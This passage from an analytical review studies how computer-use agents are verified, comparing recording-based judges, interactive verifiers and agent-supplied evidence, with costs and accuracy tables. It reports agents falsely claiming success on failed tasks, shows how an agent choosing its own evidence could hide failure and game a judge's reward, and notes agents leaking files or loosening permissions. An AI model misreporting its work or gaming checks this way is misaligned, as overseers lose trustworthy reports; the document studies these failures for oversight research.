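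The number and choice of screenshots mattered much less. Replacing the last five with the last three, or with the first and the last two, changed average accuracy by less than half a point. Varying the number from one to sixteen produced no clear trend. The hard subset may be different, since more screenshots helped there in the VeriCUA experiments described earlier.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the judges rely more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, which is why a confident claim of success misleads them. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show it directly. The text covers the whole attempt, while the five screenshots cover only its end, so removing the text also removes most of the judge's information about earlier steps. Removing the reasoning, where an agent is most likely to claim success, had a fairly small effect. A more direct test would change only the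 agent's closing claim and measure how many verdicts changed.

Averages also hide changes in individual verdicts. Running the same judge again on the same recording, with some randomness in its output, changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts. Changes from success to failure and from failure to success largely cancel out in a benchmark score. In training, however, each verdict is the reward for a particular attempt, so a wrong verdict gives that attempt the wrong reward.

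A developer might hope to correct such errors by asking several judges and taking a majority vote. If three judges were each right 90% of the time and made independent errors, the majority would be right about 97% of the time:

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$$

A vote among the top three judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, and it cost several times as much. A vote can correct one judge's random mistake, but the judges tended to make mistakes on the same attempts, even when they came from different companies.

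For 99% of the attempts, at least one judge gave the right verdict. Sun and colleagues read this as a sign that the correct answer is almost always somewhere in the pool. But a pool of two judges, one that always accepts and one that always rejects, would score 100% without providing any information about the attempts.

Letting a judge reason for longer didn't help much either. It added 2.8 points for one of the weakest judges but only 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6.

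### What a verdict costs

A developer can pay for a better judge, but Claude Opus 4.8 costs eight to ten cents per verdict, which adds up quickly. Sun and colleagues give the example of a modest training run with 200 updates, 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts at each task. The 51,200 verdicts would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 or $2,300 with GPT-5.5.

A large company could afford this, but it is a serious expense for a university group that needs many runs. The Universal Verifier could cost far more with the same model, because it makes about 65 model calls for a typical attempt, while these judges make one.

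Sun and colleagues trained two cheaper judges, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B, which have 9 billion and 35 billion parameters. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they collected more than 320,000 verdicts from strong judges. They kept an attempt only if the judges were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest disagreed, and about 85% of attempts passed this filter. The models first learned to imitate the judges' explanations and verdicts on those attempts. They then went through a short round of reinforcement learning on about 3,100 attempts, mostly false successes, that the trained judge got wrong at first but sometimes got right when it tried again.

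The smaller model started from Qwen3.5-9B, which is in the last row of the table. Costs are for one pass over the full set.

| Judge | Cost | Accuracy, full set | Accuracy, hard subset | Hard successes accepted | Hard failures rejected | Balanced accuracy, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $86.04 | 89.7% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | $45.44 | 89.5% | 67.3% | 66.3% | 67.7% | 67.0% |
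| Gemini 3 Flash | $2.02 | 87.0% | 57.0% | 86.0% | 44.4% | 65.2% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | $1.36 | 86.1% | 60.2% | 66.3% | 57.6% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $1.36 | 76.7% | 39.4% | 97.7% | 14.1% | 55.9% |

With OS-Shepherd-9B, verdicts for the same training run would cost about $68. On the full set, its accuracy is within four points of the best judge's. Many of the attempts came from much larger models, so this result gives some support to the argument that a cheap judge can supervise a capable agent. But nobody tested whether OS-Shepherd-9B could do the tasks itself, or how well it judges those it can't do.

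Training improved the small model less on the hard subset than its plain accuracy suggests. After training, the model rejected 58% of the hard failures, up from 14%, but accepted only 66% of the hard successes, down from 98%. Plain accuracy rose by 21 points because most of the subset is failures, while balanced accuracy rose by only 6. About 60% of the hard attempts that the trained model accepts are failures. The larger model did slightly better, with a balanced accuracy of 64.3%.

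OS-Shepherd-9B has the highest plain accuracy on the hard subset among similarly priced judges, and Sun and colleagues present it as the best of them. But plain accuracy favours strict judges on that subset, and Gemini 3 Flash, which costs 66 cents more for the full set, has higher balanced accuracy on both sets. OS-Shepherd's clearer advantages are that it accepts fewer failures and that developers can run it on their own machines.

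The method also limits what the model can learn. If all the strong judges accept the same failed attempt, it enters the training data as a success. Attempts on which the judges disagree are left out, although a better judge would be most useful there. So this training can teach a small model much of what expensive judges already do well, but it has no obvious way to correct the mistakes they share.

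### Missing skill or missing evidence

Judges may err because they lack skill that better training could supply, or because the recording lacks the necessary evidence. Most of the errors in OSReward seem to come from a lack of skill. In one spreadsheet task, an agent entered a plausible formula and saved the file. The formula returned zero even though the source data on the screen was plainly nonzero, and judges still accepted the attempt. The date of the documentary was visible too. People labeled the attempts by reviewing recordings, so in most of these cases the recording probably contained enough evidence to judge the attempt correctly.

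Some of the evidence was in the recording but not in the five screenshots the judges received. The remedy there may be better screenshot selection, as in WebJudge and the Universal Verifier, rather than a more capable model.

OSReward can't measure how often a recording lacks the evidence needed to judge an attempt, because its labels come from the same recordings. If the contract with the new delivery date was never saved to disk and nothing on the screen showed this, the annotators would have labelled the attempt a success, and a judge that made the same mistake would have been counted as correct. The 89.7% therefore largely excludes errors caused by hidden state, and a judge's accuracy against the true end state could be lower on tasks that change files or settings.

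Checker scripts can read some of that hidden state, so Sun and colleagues also compared judges with the scripts of three benchmarks. The best judges agreed with the scripts almost 90% of the time on phone tasks, within about six points of that on web tasks, and about three-quarters of the time on desktop tasks. Pooled over eight judges, agreement on desktop attempts fell from 76% to 57% after 16 steps. In 88% of the desktop disagreements, the judge accepted an attempt that the script had failed.

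Missing evidence would produce this pattern, since desktop tasks often end in a saved file or a stored setting. Faulty scripts would produce it too, and even OSWorld's repaired scripts reject some correct work. Long tasks may also be harder to judge, even with complete evidence.

Researchers could separate these causes by sampling the judges' errors and inspecting the saved end state for each. They would then look in the full recording for the fact that shows whether the attempt succeeded. If it is there, a better-trained judge or a better choice of screenshots could catch the error. If it isn't, as with the contract that silently failed to save, the verifier has to open the file.

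## Verifiers that go back into the software

A verifier can open the contract file after the agent stops and check whether the new delivery date was saved. To do so, an interactive verifier has to work out what to check, find it in the software and avoid changing it.

### Sending a second agent to look

*ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits verification between two models. A general-purpose model, the reasoner, reads the user's instruction and writes a short probing task. The evaluator agent, a second model that is good at operating phones, then carries out that task in the software as the agent being checked left it.

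In one case, a user wanted the note shy_king_copy.md moved from the folder StudyGuides to MeetingMinutes. The agent moved it in 11 steps and returned to StudyGuides, where a different note, final_shy_king_copy.md, was still on the screen. A judge working from the recording was misled by the similar name and marked the attempt as a failure. ProRe's reasoner told the evaluator agent to look for the note in MeetingMinutes, and the evaluator agent found it there in five steps.

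The evaluator agent then summarises the original attempt and its own search as short claims. The reasoner compares the claims, notes where the search confirms or contradicts the attempt, and gives a verdict.

Dai and colleagues tested whether probing tasks are easier than the original ones by giving both to V-Droid, a phone agent with 8 billion parameters. On AndroidWorld, it completed 53.6% of the original tasks in an average of 14.7 steps, and 66.7% of the probing tasks in an average of 6.2. On AndroidLab, another set of phone tasks, it completed 27.5% of the original tasks and 65.9% of the probing tasks. V-Droid failed about a third of the probing tasks on both sets, even though they only require reaching the right page, without editing anything there.

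Some probing tasks are also easier because they check less than the user wanted. One user wanted duplicate expenses deleted but one copy of each kept. The reasoner wrote a task to verify that the list had no duplicates, a check that an agent could pass by deleting every expense. Another user wanted transactions copied from a note into an expense app, and the reasoner sent the evaluator agent to look for them in the note-taking app. The claims about the original attempt may catch some of these mistakes, but the probe itself wouldn't.

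On V-Droid's attempts at AndroidWorld, ProRe agreed with the benchmark's scripts 93.1% of the time, compared with 88.8% for a version that didn't probe. With a simple prompt for choosing what to probe, probing mainly made the verdicts stricter. False successes fell from 7.7% to 2.6% of all attempts, but false rejections rose from 3.4% to 7.9%. With the reasoner's own probing tasks and the comparison of claims, both error rates were 3.4%.

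### Recording first, live software last

VAGEN, the verifier by Cui and colleagues, uses one model for the whole investigation and starts with the cheapest evidence:

1. It reads the instruction, a summary of the agent's steps and the final screenshot. If these settle the matter, it stops.
2. Otherwise, it asks for earlier screenshots from the steps that seem relevant.
3. Only if those are inconclusive does it run commands or click through the live software.

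It ends with a verdict and a confidence of low, medium or high. A separate model call writes the summary, keeping what the agent saw and did but discarding its plans because they may contain mistakes. Keeping the plans made almost no difference when the agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, but lowered accuracy by 2.2 points when it was the much weaker UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

Cui and colleagues also ran ProRe on the same desktop attempts. VAGEN judged 83.1% of Claude's attempts correctly, taking an average of 17.4 steps, while ProRe judged 80.2% correctly and took an average of 25.2 steps. They attribute part of the difference to ProRe's reasoner, which generates probing tasks without access to the recording or the software and can therefore produce tasks that make no sense in that software.

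Those figures are based on the assumption that the benchmark's scripts are correct. Against human labels, VAGEN was 92.9% accurate and ProRe 87.3%. Cui and colleagues also checked every attempt that the scripts had passed and found no failures. They kept the script's verdict when the two annotators disagreed about a rejected attempt.

A verifier that always answered "fail" would score 77.6% on the attempts by UI-TARS-1.5-7B, so that is the score to beat. All the judges in the table ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

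| Evidence the judge used | Accuracy, script labels | Compared with always "fail" | Accuracy, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot | 72.9% | −4.7 | 79.8% |
| Final screenshot, last two actions | 74.8% | −2.8 | 81.2% |
| Final screenshot, all actions | 75.1% | −2.5 | 82.2% |
| The same, with the task split into sub-goals | 75.3% | −2.3 | 82.0% |
| Last 15 screenshots, all actions | 77.8% | +0.2 | 85.3% |
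| Last 15 screenshots | 78.9% | +1.3 | 86.7% |
| Live software (ProRe) | 81.2% | +3.6 | 88.4% |
| Recording, then live software (VAGEN) | 85.0% | +7.4 | 93.4% |

By the scripts' labels, the four judges that saw only one screenshot did worse than a verifier that ignored the evidence, and the two that saw 15 did about as well as it did. Only the interactive verifiers were clearly better. But the judge that saw only the final screenshot still had a balanced accuracy of about 61%, somewhat better than guessing. The human labels imply that the agent succeeded about 30% of the time, so a verifier that always answered "fail" would be right about 70% of the time. All eight judges did better than that.

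### The price of a probe

Access to the live software raised VAGEN's accuracy in judging Claude's attempts from 78.5% to 83.1%, but also raised its average number of steps from 6.4 to 17.4. Each additional correct verdict therefore took roughly 240 extra steps. For the weaker agent's attempts, it took about 145.

Most of the extra steps and most of the benefit came from clicking through the interface. A version that could run shell commands and Python but couldn't click was right 79.4% of the time and took 7.2 steps. It got only about three more of the 361 verdicts right than the version without live access, a difference that could easily be chance. Looking at earlier screenshots seems to be a more efficient use of steps. Without them, VAGEN was right 80.5% of the time and took 21.3 steps, because it had to spend more time in the live software.

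These comparisons all use script labels, because human labelling was too expensive to repeat for every version. Some of the verdicts counted as errors were therefore correct, so the accuracy lost to a probe could be higher or lower than measured.

Dai and colleagues estimate that ProRe costs 6.3 cents per attempt, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 cents for four judges that read only the recording. But the 6.3 cents covers only writing the probing tasks and reasoning about the claims, so it appears to leave out the evaluator agent's own steps. Their estimates also imply that one attempt by a large agent costs about 92 cents, so even an expensive verdict adds little to the total.

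Whether the extra accuracy is worthwhile depends partly on how it affects training. In the training runs by Cui and colleagues, the two judges that probed the software gave the best results, and the agent trained on ProRe's verdicts finished 3.8 points behind the one trained on VAGEN's.

### Observed facts and the agent's claims

VeriCUA, the verifier by Sun and colleagues, inspects the application before deciding what success requires. For the contract, it might check which program is open and where it saves documents. It would then write a rubric with two requirements, that the delivery date is 3 June and that the file on the disk contains the change.

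The folder the verifier found is only a place to look, not a third requirement. Otherwise, it would fail an agent that saved the contract elsewhere, even though the user never named a location.

Each piece of evidence is then labeled attested or asserted. Attested evidence is an observation of the software's state, such as a screenshot taken after an action, the contents of a file or the result of a database query. Asserted evidence records what the agent intended or claimed, such as its final message or a screenshot from just before it clicked a button. Asserted evidence can suggest where to look, but it cannot establish that a requirement has been met.

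In the contract example, the agent's report that it saved the file and the record of the keys it pressed are both asserted evidence. The screenshot with the new date is attested evidence, but only of what the window displayed. To confirm that the change was saved, the verifier has to read the file.

The program that runs the checks, not the model, assigns these labels. It also rejects any finding that cites a check the verifier never ran. This prevents the model from treating the agent's claims as proof, but the model can still misread a genuine file.

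The rules for a verdict require stronger evidence of failure than of success. On live software, one attested reading of stored data is enough to mark a requirement as met, but marking it as unmet takes two separate checks that refute it. The second check makes sense because the first may have looked in the wrong place, and VeriCUA treats a search that finds nothing as weak evidence for the same reason. An attempt succeeds if every mandatory requirement is met and fails if any is unmet. Otherwise, the verifier abstains.

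VeriCUA can also work from a recording, but then it has no file to open. If the recording doesn't settle whether a requirement was met, VeriCUA falls back on the verdict of an ordinary judge that read the recording once. It did this on 23% of the WebArena attempts.

### What abstaining does to the scores

Sun and colleagues tested VeriCUA on live software against two alternatives, all using Gemini 3 Flash. One was a judge that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot. The other was a script that the model wrote for each task and ran once, with full access to the device. The false-success rate in the table is the share of failed attempts that the verifier accepted. Abstentions count as rejections.

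| Software | Verifier | Accuracy | False-success rate | Share decided | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Screenshot judge | 78.4% | 15.4% | 100% | 77.5% |
| AndroidWorld | Generated script | 82.4% | 16.9% | 100% | 82.7% |
| AndroidWorld | VeriCUA | 90.5% | 7.7% | 82% | 90.3% |
| OSWorld | Screenshot judge | 73.4% | 27.9% | 100% | about 74% |
| OSWorld | Generated script | 75.9% | 25.9% | 100% | about 76% |
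| OSWorld | VeriCUA | 79.5% | 13.9% | 78% | about 79% |
| ScienceBoard | Screenshot judge | 71.6% | 24.8% | 100% | about 68% |
| ScienceBoard | Generated script | 76.9% | 21.7% | 100% | about 75% |
| ScienceBoard | VeriCUA | 86.4% | 5.4% | 70% | about 77% |

The AndroidWorld rows seem to cover only 74 attempts, 41 of them failures. Their precision and recall imply that VeriCUA accepted 3 of those failures, the screenshot judge 6 and the script 8. The false-success rates would then be about 7%, 15% and 20%, slightly different from the published ones.

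On ScienceBoard's scientific software, VeriCUA's accuracy is 9.5 points higher than the generated script's, but its balanced accuracy is only about 2 points higher. The published figures are detailed enough to reconstruct why. The agent succeeded in 40 of its 169 attempts:

| VeriCUA on ScienceBoard | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt succeeded | 24 | 3 | 13 | 40 |
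| Attempt failed | 7 | 85 | 37 | 129 |

The 86.4% counts 37 failed attempts as correctly judged even though VeriCUA gave no verdict on them. A verifier that never gave a verdict would score 76% by this measure. VeriCUA gave a correct verdict on 109 attempts, or 64%, and a wrong one on only 10.

When it did reach a verdict, it was right 91.6% of the time on ScienceBoard, 88.7% on OSWorld and 95.1% on AndroidWorld. Those attempts were probably easier than the ones it left undecided. Sun and colleagues don't report the other two verifiers' accuracy on the same attempts, so comparing these figures with the overall accuracy of those two is somewhat unfair to them.

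Abstaining is still useful to a developer choosing training examples. On ScienceBoard, 77% of the attempts that VeriCUA accepted were successes, compared with 51% for the generated script. The script accepted more of the successes, 29 of the 40, but it also accepted 28 failures. The model had written the script without inspecting the unfamiliar programs, and the script rarely caught an agent that falsely reported success. VeriCUA rejected about 80% of these false reports across the three sets of tasks.

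Some of VeriCUA's false successes may be mistakes in the benchmark. Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of the 28 on OSWorld to official scripts that wrongly failed the agent. If they are right, VeriCUA's actual false-success rate there is closer to 5% than to 14%.

### Knowing what to look for

Access to the software helps a verifier only if it checks for the right things. In *SCOUT*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied verifiers that had to decide whether the agent had caused harm as well as whether it had completed the task. One agent, asked to convert a receipt to PDF, uploaded it to an outside service. A verifier that checked only for the PDF would pass the attempt and miss the privacy risk.

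They adapted VAGEN and the verifier by Shi and colleagues to this job by adding general safety criteria to the verifiers' prompts. The table gives F1 scores on desktop tasks. Every verifier ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, and the agent they judged ran on Qwen3.6-35B. The positive class is completed attempts in the first column and unsafe attempts in the second.

| Verifier | Completion F1 | Unsafe F1 |
|---|---|---|
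| Judge that saw every screenshot | 56.7 | 69.1 |
| Verifier by Shi and colleagues | 68.6 | 38.9 |
| VAGEN | 68.7 | 29.4 |
| SCOUT | 74.5 | 75.4 |

Probing helped the two adapted verifiers judge whether a task was completed, but they were much worse at finding harm than a judge that used only screenshots. In another test, about 30% of the same agent's attempts were unsafe. At that rate, a verifier that labeled every attempt unsafe would have an F1 of about 46, which is higher than either adapted verifier's score.

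SCOUT therefore makes the model write its checklist in a separate request, before it has any tools. GPT-5.6 Terra used an average of 1,642 tokens to reason about the list this way, compared with 204 when it had tools and was asked to write the list and investigate in one go. The resulting checks led SCOUT to some well-hidden evidence. For example, after one agent changed file permissions, SCOUT found that every user of the computer could now read databases of passwords and other credentials.

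The comparison has weaknesses. Chen and colleagues had to rebuild parts of the competing verifiers themselves, and the safety labels came from the benchmark's own automated evaluator. Each interactive verifier also judged a new set of attempts, because it needed the software exactly as the agent left it.

### Keeping the end state intact

Any number of judges can review a recording at any time, but an interactive verifier needs the machine in its actual end state. The developer therefore has to leave the machine untouched, save a copy of it or recreate that state.

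Sun and colleagues could restore a saved state on an Android emulator in about 15 seconds, and one round of verification took about 100 seconds. At that rate, the modest training run described earlier, with 51,200 verdicts, would need about 1,400 hours of machine time for verification alone. Saved states of desktop machines are larger and slower to restore. Instead of restoring a saved state, ProRe can recreate an end state by repeating the agent's recorded actions on other emulators, but this works only if the software responds the same way again.

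The verifier can also damage the evidence. Suppose the contract is still open with its unsaved edit, and the verifier presses "Save" to see whether a warning appears. The file now has the right date, but only because the verifier saved it. ProRe's prompts instruct the evaluator agent not to report its own actions as those of the agent being tested, and instruct the reasoner to discard claims about accidental saves or edits. But ignoring the save doesn't restore the old file, so a later check would still find the new date.

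Those prompts seem to make the problem more likely, because two of the four examples that show the reasoner how to phrase a probing task are instructions to change something, such as making the week start on Monday in a calendar app. The examples are meant only to illustrate the tone, but a reasoner that followed them too closely would have the evaluator agent carry out the user's task instead of checking it.

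Tests of verifiers can also miss such damage. Shi and colleagues report 86.9% accuracy for their verifier. They run the benchmark's script after the verifier finishes inspecting, so that both check the same state, since software can drift between runs. But if the verifier had accidentally saved the contract, the script would also find the new date, and the verifier's mistaken verdict of "success" would count as correct.

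Developers can restrict the verifier to read-only actions. Cui and colleagues restricted their verifier, VAGEN, with a prompt instruction and a second model that screened its actions. This let them run several verifications in a row on one machine and take a majority vote. Lifting the restriction lowered accuracy only slightly, so VAGEN seems to rarely change important evidence. Cui and colleagues still recommend running it in an isolated environment, because a verifier that can run commands can also delete files.

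VeriCUA has stronger safeguards against changing what it inspects. It can use only a fixed list of reading commands, and the program that runs them compares the data they target before and after they run. Even so, reading the clipboard changes what is on the phone's screen, so VeriCUA does that last. Strict limits also rule out some informative tests, such as restarting a browser to see which page opens.

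None of this solves the problem of access to live services. On the phone, VeriCUA had root access, which is complete control of the device, and could read every database that the benchmark's own script could read. A bookshop won't grant that access, so a verifier there can only look at the pages its user can see. When Sun and colleagues limited VeriCUA to the phone's interface, it accepted 58% of the successes instead of 88%. The bookshop may be a more favourable case, because an order page is easier to find than many phone settings. But a verifier there couldn't restore the account after a mistaken click, and for some tasks, looking changes the result. If a user wanted certain emails left unread, a verifier that opened one to check its contents would mark it as read.

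### When the judge needs the agent's own skill

A verifier that has to click through menus is itself an interface agent. Dai and colleagues measured how much the choice of agent matters by running ProRe with different evaluator agents and the same reasoner. The second column is the agent's success rate when it performs AndroidWorld tasks itself. M3A is a general framework that lets a language model operate a phone.

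| Evaluator agent | Success rate as an agent | ProRe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-Droid-8B | 59.5% | 93.1% |
| M3A with GPT-5 | 56.9% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 45.3% | 85.7% |
| M3A with GPT-4o | 41.3% | 88.3% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 35.7% | 86.2% |

Without probing the software, ProRe was right 88.8% of the time, so probing with the three weaker evaluator agents seems to have made its verdicts slightly worse.

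That could not happen if an unsuccessful probe simply left the judge where it was. Suppose a judge is right with probability $b$ from the recording alone. A probe gives it the right answer with probability $s$, misleads it with probability $m$, and otherwise leaves its verdict unchanged. If these chances don't depend on whether the judge was right to begin with, its accuracy after probing is

$$b' = s + (1 - s - m)\,b$$

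This is higher than $b$ only if

$$\frac{s}{m} > \frac{b}{1-b}$$

For a judge that is right 88.8% of the time, the ratio on the right is about 8, so the probe has to find the right answer about eight times for every time it misleads the judge. Probing has to be more skilful when the judge is already more accurate.

A small model can be better at operating an interface than a large one. V-Droid, with 8 billion parameters, was the best of the five evaluator agents, while UI-TARS-72B, with nine times as many, was among the worst. So a small verifier can work if its developers have trained it to operate the software. But V-Droid was also the best of the five at performing the tasks, so it is a poor example of a weak judge supervising a strong agent.

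The main tests on live software also didn't have verifiers judge agents stronger than themselves. VeriCUA used the same model to perform and to verify. VAGEN ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and judged attempts by Claude itself and by a much weaker agent. In ProRe's main tests, V-Droid judged its own attempts and those of agents that were no better. These tests show that interactive verifiers can reliably judge agents no stronger than themselves, but the argument for using a cheap model as the judge requires them to judge stronger agents.

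How much skill the verifier needs depends on how it can get the evidence. If the recording contains the evidence, the verifier needs no skill at operating the software. If it can read files and databases, it only needs to know where programs keep their data. A model that can't navigate a browser's menus may still be able to read the browser's settings file. The verifier needs the agent's skill at operating the software only when the recording lacks the evidence and the interface is the only way to get it.

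Dai and colleagues propose using one model as both agent and verifier, so that training improves both and the verifier keeps up with the agent. They left testing this to future work. The verifier would also share the agent's blind spots. For example, a model that doesn't know about a second browser profile will change the setting in the wrong profile when acting as the agent, then check that same profile and accept the result when acting as the verifier.

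## Making the agent supply the evidence

An interactive verifier has to find the right file or menu, but the agent has usually just had it open. Developers could therefore require the agent to prove its success before it stops. For the contract with the new delivery date, the agent would save the file, reopen it and submit a screenshot showing 3 June. The judge would only have to read the screenshot.

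In the earlier step count, the agent took $f + c$ steps to find the right place and make the change, and the judge took $f' + r$ to find it and read the result. If the agent spends $e$ extra steps on displaying the result, the work becomes

$$\text{agent: } f + c + e \qquad\qquad \text{judge: } r$$

Supplying evidence often takes little extra work because the agent has already found the relevant parts of the interface. The agent is also still in the live software, so nobody has to preserve the machine for a later inspection.

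### How SmartSnap works

In *SmartSnap*, Cai, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained phone agents to supply evidence of their own work. The agents tap, swipe and type as usual, then end each attempt with an extra action, "submit", which contains a closing message and lists one to three steps from the attempt by number. A program retrieves the action taken at each listed step and the screen that followed, so the agent can choose its evidence but can't alter it.

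The agent can submit earlier steps because the last screen may not show the result, for instance if the agent filled in a table and then returned to the home page. If no step so far would convince a judge, the prompt encourages the agent to take more. Cai and colleagues give the example of installing a browser extension. When the agent clicks "Add extension", the dialog disappears, which doesn't show whether the installation worked. The agent should then look for the extension's icon in the toolbar and submit that screen.

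The judge is DeepSeek-R1, a language model that can't read images, so it gets each screen as structured text. It sees the instruction, the closing message and the submitted steps, but not the rest of the recording. It must assume that anything the evidence doesn't show did not happen. It judges the same evidence three times, and the attempt passes if at least two verdicts are favourable. Apart from a penalty for badly formatted answers, the reward is in essence

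$$R = 0.2\,v + 0.8\,c - \lambda\,|E|$$

where $v$ is 1 if the evidence is relevant to the task, $c$ is 1 if the judge also accepts it as proof of success, $|E|$ is the number of steps submitted and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The last term discourages agents from overwhelming the judge with material.

The judge's prompt also includes conventions for several kinds of app. For example, expenses normally appear as negative numbers, and an alarm counts as set only if its switch is on. Unfamiliar software may need more of these rules, but adding a few is much less work than writing a script for every task.

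### Success rates and judging cost

In training, the models first imitated demonstrations that included evidence, then practised on the same 726 tasks with the judge's verdicts as rewards. The table shows success rates on AndroidLab's 138 test tasks.

| Model | Before training | After ordinary demonstrations | After demonstrations with evidence | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
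| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 20.3% | 23.9% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.3% | 20.3% | 30.2% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.1% | 19.6% | 26.8% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.1% | 22.5% | 29.0% | 34.8% |

Cai and colleagues emphasise the gain of 26 points for the two 8-billion-parameter models, which compares the finished agent with an untrained one. Training on ordinary demonstrations alone produced a good part of that gain. Demonstrations with evidence worked better than ordinary ones, but they also came from different models, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which may have been better at the tasks. Reinforcement learning then added between 0.3 and 9.4 points. With 138 test tasks, chance alone could account for several points of any of these gains.

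A different model, GLM-4, scored the test attempts from the full recordings, so the gains don't just reflect the training judge's errors. But the experiment didn't compare this agent with one trained on verdicts from a judge that read the whole recording, so it shows that agents can learn from verdicts on a few screens, but not whether they learn better from these than from verdicts on full recordings.

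The effect on judging cost is also uncertain. By the end of training, agents submitted an average of about 1.5 steps as evidence. A judge that reads each step three times reads about 4.5 screens per attempt, compared with 15 if it reads every step of a 15-step attempt once. Cai and colleagues claim that this resolves the trade-off between cost and reliability, but they don't report how many tokens or how much money it saved, or how often the judge was right. The agents took fewer steps as training went on, so they did not become slower.

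The Llama model eventually submitted only its last screen, so its judge did much the same job as one that always reads the final screenshot and doesn't need the agent to choose any evidence.

Cui and colleagues left SmartSnap out of their comparison of verifiers because it jointly trains an agent to complete tasks and to prove it completed them. A developer can't use SmartSnap to judge recordings from an agent that never learned to submit evidence.

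### A saved file, a cheap flight and a missing edition

Reopening the contract is nearly ideal proof that the new date was saved, because the old date should reappear if the save failed. The proof holds only if the judge can see which file the agent opened and the program has not restored the edit from a recovery copy.

Agents often don't gather evidence that a task succeeded unless something requires it. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), which compares agents that use the screen with agents that use typed commands, describes several attempts in which screen-based agents declared success without checking the exported file or saved state. *CANDID* (2026) adds a check when a desktop agent tries to stop. A model looks for visible or recorded evidence that a save, export or message went through. If it finds none, the agent has to continue and gets feedback on what is missing. A rejection at this point adds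 a few steps, whereas a rejection after the attempt would discard the work.

A screenshot of a reopened file isn't always enough evidence that a task was done correctly. In an example from *OpenComputer*, an agent typed one long entry into a single spreadsheet cell instead of filling two adjacent cells, and the sheet looked almost correct. It would look the same after being reopened, so the agent would have to select each cell or print the stored values to show what each cell contains.

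To show that it found the cheapest flight to Lisbon, the agent can submit the sorted list with the filters visible, which is a short certificate if the list can be trusted. In the suitcase example, though, the proof would take about 30 pages, and SmartSnap allows three. The agent could summarise the other pages in its message, but then the judge would again be trusting the agent's own account.

Cai and colleagues provide little evidence about such claims. Their tasks in the navigation app Maps.me include finding the shortest route, but three of the four trained models completed none of the tasks in that app.

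Proving that something is absent is even harder. Suppose a user wants a large-print paperback of *Middlemarch* and the agent reports that the shop doesn't sell one. The agent can submit an empty results page for "Middlemarch large print", but the shop would show the same page if it listed the book as "large type". A complete list of the shop's editions would show whether the agent is right, but without one, the agent can only submit more searches that found nothing.

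SmartSnap instructs its agents never to report that a task is impossible, and its judge must fail any agent that does, even one that supplies supporting evidence. SmartSnap's reason is that the agent has probably just failed to find the right screen. The rule is sensible if every training task has a solution, but it teaches the agent that honestly reporting that something is missing never succeeds. Agents are already poor at giving such reports. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks across several Windows applications, the best model on infeasible tasks succeeded only 25% of the time.

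### The agent chooses what to show

An agent that picks its own evidence can leave out a screen that shows its failure. In one of Sun and colleagues' recordings, a map showed a closer park than the one the agent recommended. If that agent had picked its own evidence, it would have had no reason to include the map, especially if it hadn't noticed the closer park.

Choice also makes a judge's mistakes more likely to matter. Suppose a failed attempt has 30 screens, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking to the judge like proof of success. A screen picked at random fools the judge 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of the 30 would do so is

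$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 79\%$$

An agent that learned to recognise those screens could submit one of them, and SmartSnap's reward does not discourage this. An agent that submits a relevant screen and admits failure gets 0.2, before a small penalty for each step. If it instead claims success with an equally relevant screen, it gets 0.2 if the judge rejects the claim and 1 if the judge accepts it, before the same penalty.

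Agents make many false claims even without such training. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) examined 125 failed tasks from a system that runs several screen-operating agents in parallel, and the system had reported success in 111 of them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) counted only agent designs that explicitly signal completion, and found that they claimed success in 75.8% of their failures on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps that agents operate through code. Rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 89% within a benchmark. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) found that text-based browser agents usually stopped too early, while agents that worked only through the screen often had the opposite problem and never declared that they were done.

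The most detailed evidence on whether agents notice their own failures comes from simulated robot tasks. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents, Claude Code running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running on GPT-6 Astra, operate robot arms in 30 simulations, such as setting a table or lining up dominoes. A separate program checked the physical outcome to determine whether each attempt had succeeded. Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed attempts, and Codex did so at the end of 70.9%.

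Because the agents claimed completion in more than nine attempts out of ten, their claims were weak evidence of success. The published rates imply that Claude Code succeeded in about 70% of all its attempts and 74% of those it declared complete. For Codex, the figures are about 72% and 78%.

Bai and colleagues then used a fresh session of GPT-6 Astra as a judge, giving it the instruction and the last camera images the agent had received. On 23 of the tasks, it recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, while confirming at least 95% of each agent's true ones. In one case, Codex reported that it had lined up four dominoes but that one had fallen over. The judge saw from the image that the fallen domino broke the chain. Codex and the judge used the same underlying model, so an inability to read the images doesn't explain why their assessments differed.

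This is good evidence that a separate judge can catch failures that the agent overlooks. However, the 23 tasks exclude six whose outcome is hard to see in a final image, such as playing a tune, and one that neither agent completed. Detection rates may also be lower for software than for these physical tasks, because a desktop screenshot may not show that a file is unsaved. The agents weren't required to supply evidence, and they usually didn't take another look before making a false claim. Having to choose a convincing image might have made them do so.

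A false claim may not reflect a judgement about the task. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), another study of agents acting in a physical setting, found that agents made many false claims after making no progress. They may have misjudged the situation, or they may have used the claim as a default way to end the attempt.

### Records that the agent cannot write

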